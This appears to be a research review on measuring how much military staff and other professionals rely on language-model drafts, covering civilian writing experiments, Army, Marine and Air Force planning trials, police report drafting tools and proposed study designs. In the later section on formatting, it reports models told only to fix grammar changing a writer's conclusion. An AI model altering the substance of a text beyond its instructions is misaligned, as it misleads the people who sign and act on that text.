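The researchers call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases where adoption does harm. The distinction is sensible because they had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand and did not grade the participants' writing, so copying a sound suggestion might have improved that writing.

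### Copying, overlap and time pressure

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used the civilian task most like staff work. Its 393 participants acted as city council members. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the city's water and offered to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants wrote an essay recommending whether to accept, using seven documents that included a leaked cost estimate, a trade union's resolution and a government brochure on the chemical. Some documents were more relevant or trustworthy than others.

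The researchers gave about half of the participants 10 minutes and the rest 30. They also randomly varied when people could use a chatbot that had access to all seven documents. It was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument on a fixed list, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each invented fact, writing error or repeated argument.

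| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | People who pasted its text (10 / 30 minutes) | Essay words overlapping with its answers (10 / 30 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 8% / 14% | 39% / 36% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 6% / 12% | 51% / 49% |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 4% / 15% | 40% / 34% |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | none | not measured |

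Few people pasted the chatbot's text into their essays, but 64% to 94% of people with access to it, depending on the group, wrote essays that had some overlap with its text. To measure overlap, the researchers matched each essay sentence with the chatbot sentence that shared the most words with it, then counted the shared words. The percentages in the last column are averages among people whose essays had any overlap.

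A headquarters that logged only copying and pasting would therefore miss most of the resemblance between its products and a model's text. But the study has no baseline for similarity, so it can't show how much of the overlap came from everyone using the same seven documents. The researchers could have measured one by comparing the essays written without a chatbot to the answers it gave other participants.

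The chatbot's effect on essay scores depended on how much time people had. The two groups that had it from the start scored highest when given 10 minutes and lowest when given 30. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but most of the differences between individual groups were not. With 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start was significantly better than getting it late, but not significantly better than having no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups' scores differed significantly. The experiment is good evidence that the chatbot's effect depends on time, but weaker evidence that it helps people with little time or harms people with more.

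Zhi and colleagues also compared the arguments in each essay with those in the chatbot's answers, which is close to measuring content survival. Among people without a chatbot, those given 30 minutes made 2.10 more arguments of their own than those given 10. The difference was 1.80 among people who got the chatbot late and only 0.07 among those who had it throughout. The researchers suggest that people who started with the chatbot became anchored to their first ideas.

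That comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who had the chatbot throughout. With 30 minutes, its answers gave them an average of 6.73 valid arguments. If they thought of one of these independently, the researchers still counted it as overlapping. Counting every valid argument avoids this problem and gives a less extreme result. With the extra time, people who had the chatbot throughout gained 1.16 arguments, and people without it gained 2.09.

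Other records are consistent with early access reducing people's own work on the problem. Among those with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without it. They also remembered the main ideas of fewer documents afterwards, scoring 2.03 out of 7 on a memory test, compared with 2.99. Similarly, an officer who starts from a draft might finish with a usable estimate but know less about the reports behind it, and so be less able to answer the commander's questions.

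The group that got the chatbot late provides the most direct evidence of where an idea came from. The researchers saved each essay just before access began and compared it with the final version. Of the 48 people with 30 minutes, 15 became less one-sided during the last third. Eight of these had originally argued only against the offer, and they added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's answers.

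One participant had written an essay against accepting the money, then asked the chatbot whether the city should take it. The chatbot listed pros and cons. The final essay had a new passage saying the offer would bring immediate financial relief and end the litigation. That passage was not in the earlier saved version, so the chatbot very probably prompted it. Asking an officer to write down her view before she opens a draft allows the same kind of comparison. The example also shows that a model can add something useful to a nearly finished product while supplying only a small share of its words.

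### How much people change a draft

People who edit a draft thoroughly can still leave much of its style in place without noticing. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied 81 people doing personal writing such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote two pieces without AI. For four more pieces, they listed the details they wanted to include, a model turned each list into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves.

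The researchers measured style with text vectors from a model that tells authors apart by how they write. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style by 0.55 standard deviations. But the edited texts were still much closer to the language model's style than to the writer's own, by 1.43 standard deviations. Edited texts by different people also resembled each other more than the same people's unaided texts did.

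The writers did not seem to notice the gap, since they rated the edited texts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. The measured gap may be somewhat too large, because the unaided texts were on different subjects from the edited ones and each person wrote only two of them. Even so, an officer's feeling that an order is in her own words is not good evidence of how much of the draft she changed.

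This experiment also shows that a model's style can survive in a text whose content came mainly from the writer. The participants supplied the details before the model wrote anything, but they still reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. One replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". An order that a model wrote up from an officer's finished concept could likewise read like the model's work.

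Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, used a measure that partly allows for this. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words. In another, 400 people wrote advertisements of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group had a chatbot and had to use it at least once. Of those with access, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the advertisement writers asked it for a complete draft.

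To measure how much of a story came from the chatbot, the researchers checked whether each run of ten consecutive words had appeared in the chatbot's answers. They did not count runs that had already appeared in the writer's own request. If an officer typed "hold the eastern bank with one battalion and keep the rest in reserve", she would get credit for the phrase if the chatbot repeated it, but not if the chatbot reworded her idea.

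The score depends heavily on the length of the runs. If a writer changed every tenth word of a draft, text survival by edit distance would be 0.90, but this measure would be 0 because no run of ten words would remain. For the advertisements, the researchers used runs of three words because the texts were shorter, and the same edits would then give a score of about 0.70. Short runs can also match text that didn't come from the chatbot, since all the writers received the camera's specifications and might have repeated them anyway. Jo and Raghavan tried other run lengths and a measure based on text vectors, and all of them put the participants in much the same order.

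In both experiments, most people kept either a large share of the chatbot's text or very little of it, so an average would describe few of them. Average weight of advice has the same problem when people tend to adopt or decline advice outright. Showing the full spread of scores would be more useful in a military study than reporting that officers kept an average of, say, 60% of the draft.

The amount people kept also depended on what the researchers paid them for. Half of the participants competed for originality bonuses, while the others earned a bonus for meeting a quality standard. Among people who wrote advertisements with the chatbot, the median share of text that came from it was 0.67 when the bonus was for originality and 0.87 when it was for quality. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a text survival score from an exercise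 with no time limit would be little help in predicting how much of a draft staff keep on a night shift with an order due at dawn.

Editing changed the stories' wording more than it changed their deeper similarities. The chatbot's first drafts were much alike, and many opened with a character waking up. By the time people submitted their stories, those written with and without the chatbot were almost equally varied on measures of shared wording. But on most measures using text vectors, the stories written with the chatbot were still more alike. The researchers think the vectors picked up similarities in narrative and style that remained after people changed the words. If the same thing happened in a headquarters, orders could look like independent work while the plans in them stayed close to those the model tends to produce.

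People who kept more of the chatbot's text had more experience writing with AI. The data do not show why. Experienced users may have learned when a draft is good enough, or people who are happy to use AI text may use AI more often. Either way, a study of officers who are new to language models may not predict what they will do after a year of use.

The time savings were small. Story writers with the chatbot spent an average of 18.6 minutes writing, compared with 20.6 minutes for those without it, even though almost all the chatbot users had asked for a full draft. Reading, judging and revising the drafts took up much of the time saved on typing.

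### Applying the findings to a military staff

Doctors who edit AI-drafted replies to patients are a closer parallel to military staff than story writers are, because doctors are responsible for what they send and a mistake can hurt someone. In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, cancer doctors' edited replies were more similar to the model's drafts than to replies the doctors wrote unaided. Biro and colleagues reported in 2025 that primary care doctors in a simulation sent some drafts containing errors without editing them. None of the five studies described above planted errors in drafts, so they cannot show how often people would miss one.

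Together, the civilian studies make it likely that officers who see a draft will produce something closer to it than they would have written alone, but they give little basis for predicting how much closer. Every participant worked alone, and none of the studies measured what happens when several people edit a document in turn, as they do in staff work. If four officers each keep 90% of the text they receive, and their edits fall independently across the document, about 66% of the draft will remain. But officers might also edit less than they would alone because each expects a colleague to check the text.

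Length could matter just as much. The NASA participants had about 20 minutes for a 300-word draft. At that pace, a 6,000-word order would take more than six and a half hours. An officer without that much time might edit only the paragraphs she knows best, so an average for the whole document would combine carefully edited paragraphs with ones she had hardly worked on.

The participants also had no executive officer to send their work back and no commander to sign it. Such review might make officers check a draft more closely because they expect questions from the commander, or less closely because they trust the executive officer to catch mistakes.

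Officers may edit more than the people in these studies did because they have more expertise. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded anyone who knew the Mars papers well, and some participants complained about having to judge unfamiliar work. An intelligence officer editing her own running estimate usually knows the subject better than those participants did, and in Yaniv's experiments people with more knowledge gave advice less weight. But several of these studies used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If newer models write better drafts, officers could keep more of the text even if they check it just as carefully.

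## What have military trials of language-model planning measured?

Most military trials are closer to staff work than the civilian studies are, because their participants are officers working on military problems. They have mostly measured how fast people worked, how good the results looked and how much people used the tool. None of the trials described here reports text survival, content survival or weight of advice, and none compares a model's draft with the final plan or order.

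### Three orders at Fort Polk

The most detailed account of a staff drafting orders with AI comes from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that trained at Fort Polk, Louisiana. In a Modern War Institute article, three captains report that the brigade's staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. This met the one-third/two-thirds rule and, in the captains' view, was much faster than most brigades manage in such exercises. They give no times for other brigades or for their own staff working without AI.

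The staff used AI at several points. When the division's order arrived, one tool extracted the stated and implied tasks, the deadlines and the limits on the brigade, and the battalions had a warning order within an hour. Another tool produced a working draft of the mission analysis. Once the staff had a plan, AI helped keep the timelines and task lists consistent as details changed. The executive officer had a tool write awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the supporting fires if the main effort broke through thirty minutes early.

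Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation in front of a map for twenty minutes, and the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed what they said, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the order in the correct format.

The officers had supplied most of the content before the draft existed, and the transcript recorded it. Most studies lack such a record. Suppose the draft contained 50 decisions, 44 from the transcript and 6 added by the model. If the staff kept all 44 and 3 of the additions, content survival would be 47/50, or 0.94, but only 3 of the 47 surviving decisions would have come from the model. The captains report no such comparison.

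The captains report that the plans officer built the courses of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer, and did not ask the AI for any. They call this the most important finding of the rotation. But the courses of action weren't fully independent of the AI, because an AI tool had already extracted the tasks they had to accomplish. If it had missed an implied task and nobody had noticed, every course of action might have left that task out.

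The AI made serious mistakes, including wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (lines on a map that coordinate movement), invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit the chiefs' training and discipline. But the captains don't say how many errors there were, and a list of caught errors doesn't include the ones the chiefs missed. Finding those would take an independent review of the signed orders. If the chiefs caught 20 errors and the review found 5 more, their detection rate would be 80%. The captains took part in the planning they describe and urge other brigades to adopt AI with safeguards, so their article is better evidence of how the staff used the tools than of how well the tools worked.

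### Wargames with an AI referee

Students at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, used a model to judge what happened in a wargame. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), written by faculty and students, describes the exercise, which took place on 12 November 2025 with two groups of 16 officers.

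The officers had spent three days developing courses of action for a campaign in the Pacific. On each turn of the wargame, they entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet, and the model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, supplies and new intelligence. They checked this for 60 to 90 seconds, corrected anything that looked wrong and went on to the next turn.

The two groups with AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two each. The article calls this a fivefold increase, but nine seems to be the combined total for both AI groups. If they played separately, they averaged 4.5 turns each, or 2.25 to 4.5 times as many as the other groups.

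The article also reports that officers with AI identified 40% more risks and branches (alternative ways the operation might develop), but it gives no counts and doesn't explain how the college assigned officers to groups. A study of reliance would also need to separate the risks officers thought of themselves from those they read in the model's output, which the article doesn't do.

One risk came from the model's output, which on the sixth turn showed a fuel shortage at a staging base that the sustainment planners had not noticed. The officers repeatedly overruled the model, for example by raising the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile salvos. A log of every correction would have shown what share of the model's judgements they accepted, and whether they checked less carefully as the game went on.

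Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes how another staff group at the college compared two ways of instructing the model. Detailed prompts seemed to produce results that favoured friendly forces, so for the second course of action the group ran two copies of the model side by side, one with a detailed prompt and the other with only the main effort and key tasks. The officers judged the results from the less detailed prompt more realistic, but the article reports no measure of realism beyond their judgement.

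In one turn, three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies. The model left the friendly side at 75% of its combat power and the enemy at 40%, which the planners thought was too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, the model cited air and artillery support, which was fully available in the scenario. The planners had assumed this support would have little effect.

When they ran the turn again with weaker support, friendly combat power fell from 75% to 65% with weak artillery, 70% with weak air support and 55% with both. The results changed in a sensible direction when the inputs changed. The article says this proved the model's original logic sound, but it does not show that 75% was the right figure.

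The episode would have suited a weight-of-advice calculation if the planners had written down their own estimate before they saw the model's figure.

### Which planning steps officers use AI for

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model most in the early steps of planning, particularly mission analysis. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) studied four exercises in which a small number of students had access to the model. It draws on surveys and the vendor's records of use but reports no usage rates. Students who still used the model in later steps rated its answers more highly, perhaps because they had learned to use it well.

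Something similar happened at Fort Polk, where AI helped with mission analysis but officers developed the courses of action themselves. Expertise may explain part of the pattern among the Marine students. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to use the model when the exercise made him a sustainment or information planner than when he worked in his own field. In the last and largest exercise, more students had jobs that matched their specialties, and they felt less need for the model. Chapa and Cantu also found that students often asked one another instead. The drop in use could therefore be due to the planning step, the students' expertise or the way the teams worked.

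How often planners use a model is also a poor guide to how much it influences them. A planner might ask for fifty definitions and never act on the answers, then ask once what the enemy wants and base the whole defence on the reply.

*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an earlier trial at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, in which students used a model called Hermes to plan a campaign to deter an adversary. The team logged the students' questions and held informal discussions with them. Many questions were about economics, and others were about enemy doctrine, such as how a country uses its diesel submarines. The log shows what the students wanted to know, but a researcher would need to compare it with what they wrote to see whether the answers affected the plans.

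### A flawed plan at the Army War College

In May 2025, the US Army War College tested Scale AI's Donovan system in a week-long classified wargame with staff officers from US Army North, the Army headquarters for operations in North America. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography, and couldn't reliably recall earlier work. The paper doesn't report how often Donovan made errors or how its answers affected the officers' plans.

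Another game at the college offers some evidence that a model's recommendation shaped a plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that a team playing a Pacific scenario on 18 July 2025 asked Donovan for a solution early on. Its recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, yet one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the recommendation anchored the team's thinking and nearly made it lose the game.

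This concerns what a team planned to do, so it is closer to a measure of content influence than a count of surviving words would be. But it is one incident, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. People also make infeasible plans without AI, so attributing the mistake to Donovan would require a control group.

The same article describes an exercise in which student strategists developed a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, but neither mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf fault the model for not mentioning it, but the exercise's lead facilitator said that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out since it became less prominent in the news. These students might have left it out without the model, so a baseline is needed before treating a shared omission as evidence of reliance, as it is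 for shared wording.

### Comparing people with machines

The US Air Force's DASH experiments tested how quickly software could generate courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike. In the second experiment, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025), though some of the AI-generated courses of action would not have worked.

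The third trial took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and an Air Force team provided tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. People typically took 19 minutes to produce theirs, and 48% met that standard.

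This comparison favours the AI in several ways. It sets the best tool's 97% against the 48% for the human operators as a whole. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of background material, but the best tool's developers had reformatted the data to suit their software. Neither account reports how many operators took part, how many courses of action the assessors judged, or which tools used language models.

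Measuring reliance requires observing what people do with a machine's suggestions, which even a fair contest between people and machines would not show. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave operators a starting point to build from. A reliance study would look at what operators did with the remaining 20% and whether they also questioned the 80%. The Air Force may have relevant data, since the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says researchers recorded operator performance, workload and "teaming dynamics" during the second experiment.

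A smaller British study did observe people using AI suggestions. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by researchers from the simulation company CAE and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, protected a simulated site by sending a drone, a patrol boat, guards or an emergency vehicle to respond to threats. Each person completed four sessions, some with the assistant and some without, facing either 5 or 14 threats.

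| | 5 threats, no AI | 5 threats, with AI | 14 threats, no AI | 14 threats, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |

When there were 14 threats, participants investigated about two fewer with the assistant than without it, a statistically significant difference. They resolved almost the same share either way. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which left less time for watching the site.

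The study also supports distinguishing trust from use. When the number of threats rose from 5 to 14, average trust in the assistant fell from 70 to 52.5, but participants looked at it for about as long and sent it about as many messages.

Price and colleagues suggest three reasons why the assistant did not help people resolve more threats. Its advice may have been unhelpful, participants may have ignored it, or the task may have been too simple to need it. They could have tested the second explanation with their logs of the assistant's suggestions and of events in the simulation. They could have counted how often participants sent the unit the assistant suggested, and compared that with how often people without the assistant sent the same unit to the same kind of threat.

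Other trials may have measured reliance more directly. For example, the director of the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School wanted students to plan with AI by February 2026, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*. Other headquarters may have unpublished or classified results. Scale AI, which makes Donovan, calls AI wargaming experiments "weakly instrumented" in *Agentic Warfare* and says they produce too little comparative evidence. The company has a commercial interest in more experiments, but its criticism fits the trials described here.

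### What records a staff would need to keep

When several officers edit an order, the first draft and the signed version aren't enough to show who made each decision. The staff could, for example, save a copy of the river-defence order each time someone finishes editing it.

| Version | Last edited by | Fuel needed by second evening | Position of the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 90,000 litres | Behind the eastern bridge |
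| 2 | Logistics officer | 110,000 litres | Behind the eastern bridge |
| 3 | Executive officer | 90,000 litres | Behind the eastern bridge |
| 4 | Plans officer | 90,000 litres | High ground between the bridges |

Versions 1 and 4 give the same fuel figure, so comparing only those two would hide the logistics officer's objection to it.

The executive officer's reason for restoring the figure also matters. In the earlier example, the reason was that the figure matched an annex. If an officer had calculated the annex's figure from consumption tables, the final number had a source other than the draft. If the model had also written the annex, the executive officer relied on two outputs from the same model to overrule the one officer who had questioned the number. The researcher therefore needs the history of both the annex and the order.

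The version history lists the new position for the reserve as the plans officer's change because he typed it, but he may have done so because the commander rejected the old position at a briefing. Recording the briefing, or keeping a written note of each decision, would show whose idea it was. A staff that already transcribes its planning sessions, as the brigade at Fort Polk did, could do this with little extra work.

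The researcher should compare each person's edits with the version that person received. Otherwise, the executive officer would get credit for changes the logistics officer had already made. The researcher should also distinguish text that someone approved from text they didn't change. The executive officer didn't change the reserve's position behind the eastern bridge in version 3, but may have read only the fuel paragraph. Records of which paragraphs each person reviewed and when they opened source documents would help. If the logistics officer opened the consumption tables just before changing the fuel figure, that would be some evidence that the officer had checked it.

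The staff must also keep the prompts and all the model's responses, because it isn't always clear which response counts as the first draft. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build the agent for the November wargame, says she learned to refine the model's first answer through increasingly precise prompts rather than accept it. If an officer pastes only the fifth response into an order, comparing that response with the signed order would miss any earlier changes. The prompts show which ideas the officer supplied. Keeping the source documents and the exact version of the model would also let a researcher generate alternative drafts for comparison.

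### Keeping drafts of police reports

Police forces have already faced the problem of keeping AI drafts. Axon's Draft One writes a draft report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer edits the draft and signs a statement that the report is accurate. As with a military order, the person who signs is responsible for text that a model may have written.

In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, saved neither the original draft nor any later version. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. If a report contained a false sentence, nobody could tell from the records whether the officer or the AI had written it. EFF opposes police use of AI to write reports, but Axon's staff confirmed this finding. A product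 manager said the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

Some police departments could not identify which reports had started as AI drafts. The department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF it had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One".

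California then passed SB 524, which requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the final version (California State Senate press release). The bill completed the legislative process on 10 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB524*). The law defines a first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence" (FindLaw, *California Code, Penal Code*). The final report must also disclose the use of AI and name the program (Public.Law, *Penal Code section 13663*).

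The law firm LCW adds in *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports* that the software must record who used AI and who edited the report. LCW says agencies must keep all drafts, but the California Legislature's analysis of the bill mentions only the first draft. If the analysis is right, an agency could comply by keeping the first draft, the final report and a list of editors, without recording what each editor changed.

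Axon has since added a setting, off by default, that lets administrators retain original drafts and download them in a report (*Draft One User Guide*, 2026). When it is on, the software saves the draft as it was before the officer started editing, but none of the edited versions. A researcher could therefore calculate text survival by comparing the original with the final report, but could not follow the changes in between.

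The software also discards any details that the officer types or dictates before it generates the draft, though it records that the officer provided some. If the officer leaves a sentence unchanged, a researcher can't tell whether it came from the camera's audio, the officer's dictation or a model error. Analysing the Fort Polk order without the transcript would present the same difficulty.

Draft One can also require officers to edit. An agency may set a minimum change of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, and either block reports that fall short or warn the officer. Deleting or moving words counts as a change. In a 400-word draft, an officer could meet the 10% minimum by moving a 40-word paragraph without reading it, while an officer who checked every sentence and found only one wrong word would fall far short. If a military headquarters adopted such a rule, text survival would fall, but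 its officers might not do any more of the planning.

Another optional setting inserts absurd sentences that officers must delete before they can submit a report. In one of the guide's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. Deleting such a sentence shows that an officer looked at that part of the draft, but it is much weaker evidence that the officer would notice a believable mistake, such as the travel times at Fort Polk that were wrong by half an hour or more.

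## Does surviving text show reliance or convenience?

An officer may hand in most of a draft because she took the plan from it (reliance), or because she had already decided on the plan and the draft saved her typing it (convenience use). Text survival could be 0.90 in either case, so the draft and the signed order are not enough to tell the two apart.

### Four officers with the same plan

Suppose a brigade must take a town, and attacks from the north and the south are both workable. Four officers each write the order with a language model, and all four orders are for an attack from the north.

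One officer works out an attack from the north herself and dictates it, and the model puts her words into the five-paragraph format. She keeps nearly all of the model's text. A second officer has no view of his own on where to attack, so he takes the northern attack from the model's draft, but he rewrites every sentence. A third receives a draft that proposes the same attack and spends two hours checking its distances, timings and supply figures against the map and the division's order. He finds no mistakes and changes nothing. A fourth signs a draft for the northern attack without reading it, but she would have chosen the same attack if she had written the order herself.

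The table gives the result of each measure. The last two columns are for a hypothetical group of officers who all work the same way, because nobody can observe one officer planning the same mission both with and without a draft.

| How the officers use the draft | Text survival | Content survival | Approach chosen, compared with having no draft | Approach chosen, compared with having a southern draft |
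|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format their own dictation | High | High | Same | Same |
| Take the plan and reword it | Low | High | More choose north | More choose north |
| Check everything and keep it | High | High | Depends on what they would have chosen | May differ |
| Sign it unread | High | High | Same | Opposite |

Text survival is low only for the officer who reworded the draft, even though he took the order's most important decision from that draft. Content survival is high for him, as it should be, but it is also high for everyone else, including the officer who thought of the whole plan herself.

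A comparison with officers who have no draft separates reliance from convenience. Officers who dictate their plans would choose the same approaches if they typed the orders themselves. Without a draft, officers with no view of their own would probably split between the northern and southern approaches, and a draft that proposed the northern one would lead more of them to choose it.

The officer who checked everything is harder to classify. She would have caught a wrong travel time, so she did not rely on the draft for its facts. But a draft recommending the southern approach would have passed the same checks, because both approaches work. If she would have signed that one too, she relied on the draft for the choice of approach, since she could check for a bad plan without comparing the good ones.

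Comparing orders written with and without a draft can hide the reliance of officers who sign drafts unread. Suppose 20 such officers would all attack from the north without a draft, and are then given a draft with the same plan. All 20 orders are for a northern attack in both cases, so a researcher might conclude that the officers make up their own minds. But if the researcher gave them a draft for a southern attack, they would sign that too.

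The comparison with no draft measures the effect of one draft, which happened to recommend what the officers already preferred. If two drafts recommend different approaches, an officer's own preference can match only one. An officer who signs whichever draft she receives will produce a different order with each.

### Convenience as a cause of reliance

Someone could object that convenience and reliance are not alternatives. The officer who signed the order without reading it did so because reading it would have taken half an hour, so she relied on the draft for convenience.

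Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) support this view with experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people often accept a machine's mistakes as a strategic choice, not because of an unavoidable weakness in human thinking. People weigh the effort of doing or checking the work against what they expect to gain, and skip the check when it seems to take more effort than it is worth.

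For example, suppose an officer would need 20 minutes to check a draft's fuel figure. She thinks there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, and that a mistake would mean three hours of extra work for her. The expected extra work from not checking is 5% of 180 minutes, or 9 minutes, so she skips the check. If the true chance of an error is 20%, the expected extra work is 36 minutes and she has made the wrong choice. She may also be counting only her own extra work and ignoring the far greater harm to a battalion that runs out of fuel.

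Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants recruited online to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. When the AI gave only an answer, people accepted a larger share of its wrong answers in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10, which were easier to solve without help.

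In some conditions the AI also highlighted its route, which visibly crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. This reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the easier ones. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") worked less well than highlighting it, because people had to trace each step themselves. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance. When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people tested accepted a wrong answer.

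Few mistakes in an order are as easy to see as those in a maze, which has one correct exit and walls that a valid path cannot cross. The general finding still probably applies to staff work, and it would help explain why trust fell but editing did not change when Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail. It also suggests making checks faster. If a link beside the fuel figure opened the right consumption table and cut the check to 5 minutes, the officer in the example would do it even with her low estimate of the risk.

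The objection is right about motives, but reliance and convenience use still differ in whether the model or the officer decided the content. That difference predicts whether an error in the draft will be corrected. In the earlier fuel example, both officers may have wanted to save effort, but the one who had already calculated the figure would have corrected a wrong number, and the one who thought it looked about right would not have.

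That prediction holds only if the officer with her own figure reads the draft closely enough to notice that its number is different. If she assumes that the model wrote what she had in mind, her calculation will not protect the brigade.

### When formatting changes the plan

The officer who dictated her order faces the same risk. Her case counts as convenience use only if the model preserved what she said.

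In their experiment with students' essays on self-driving cars, Abdulhai and colleagues also told the models to fix grammar without changing the content. They report that even then the models often changed the writer's conclusion.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the first claim to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. The edit kept the claim that America was not ready, but dropped "perhaps" and added that this would last only until the country could introduce the cars efficiently.

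A similar change in an order could be serious. If an officer dictates "engineers prepare the western bridge for demolition" and the model writes "engineers demolish the western bridge", the brigade loses a crossing it meant to keep for as long as possible. The officer might well miss the change because the unit and bridge are still correct.

The experiment probably overstates how often a plain request for formatting would do this. The models received expert feedback that could cover an essay's claims and evidence as well as its wording, so a model told to fix only the grammar also had suggestions for changing the argument. The feedback does not explain every change, since the models shifted further towards emotional language without it. All three models were also smaller 2025 versions, and the strongest current models may follow a grammar-only instruction more faithfully.

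A staff could test its own tools by asking the people who have to carry out the order. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) takes a similar approach, defining distortion as a systematic difference in how readers perceive writers and their opinions, rather than as a change in the text. In the staff's test, some battalion planners would read the dictation transcript and others the formatted order. Both groups would then say what the brigade wanted from them, by when, and how much freedom they had. If the formatted order led to different answers, the formatting had changed the plan.

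### Measuring content influence with two drafts

Content influence is the difference between the decisions in products when comparable officers receive drafts that recommend different things. To measure it, a researcher writes two drafts from the same division order. The drafts have the same length, format and level of detail, and differ only in the approach to the town and its consequences, such as routes and artillery positions. Experienced officers outside the study confirm that both plans are workable. The researcher then gives each participant one of the drafts at random, and someone who does not know which draft the participant received records the approach in the final order.

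In a hypothetical experiment, 20 officers get a draft plan to attack from the north, and 14 of them attack from the north. Another 20 get a draft plan to attack from the south, and 6 of them attack from the north.

content influence = 14/20 − 6/20 = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

The estimate is rough because the groups are small. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 0.145, and the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 0.12 to 0.68. The draft almost certainly influenced some officers, but the true share could be anywhere from about one in eight to about two in three.

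If no officer chose an approach just to defy the draft, about 30% of the officers would have attacked from the north with either draft, 30% would have attacked from the south with either draft, and the remaining 40% followed whichever draft they received. The agreement rate would be higher, at 70%, because 28 of the 40 officers (14 in each group) matched their draft.

A third group with no draft would show which draft had more effect. If 13 of 20 officers in that group attacked from the north, the northern draft would have raised that share by 0.05 and the southern draft would have lowered it by 0.35.

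The same design works for numbers. Suppose one draft allows 10 hours for a river crossing and the other allows 16, and the officers' final orders allow an average of 12 and 14.4 hours, respectively. The orders differ by 2.4 hours, which is 0.40 of the 6-hour difference between the drafts. This ratio is something close to a group weight of advice, and no one has to give an initial estimate.

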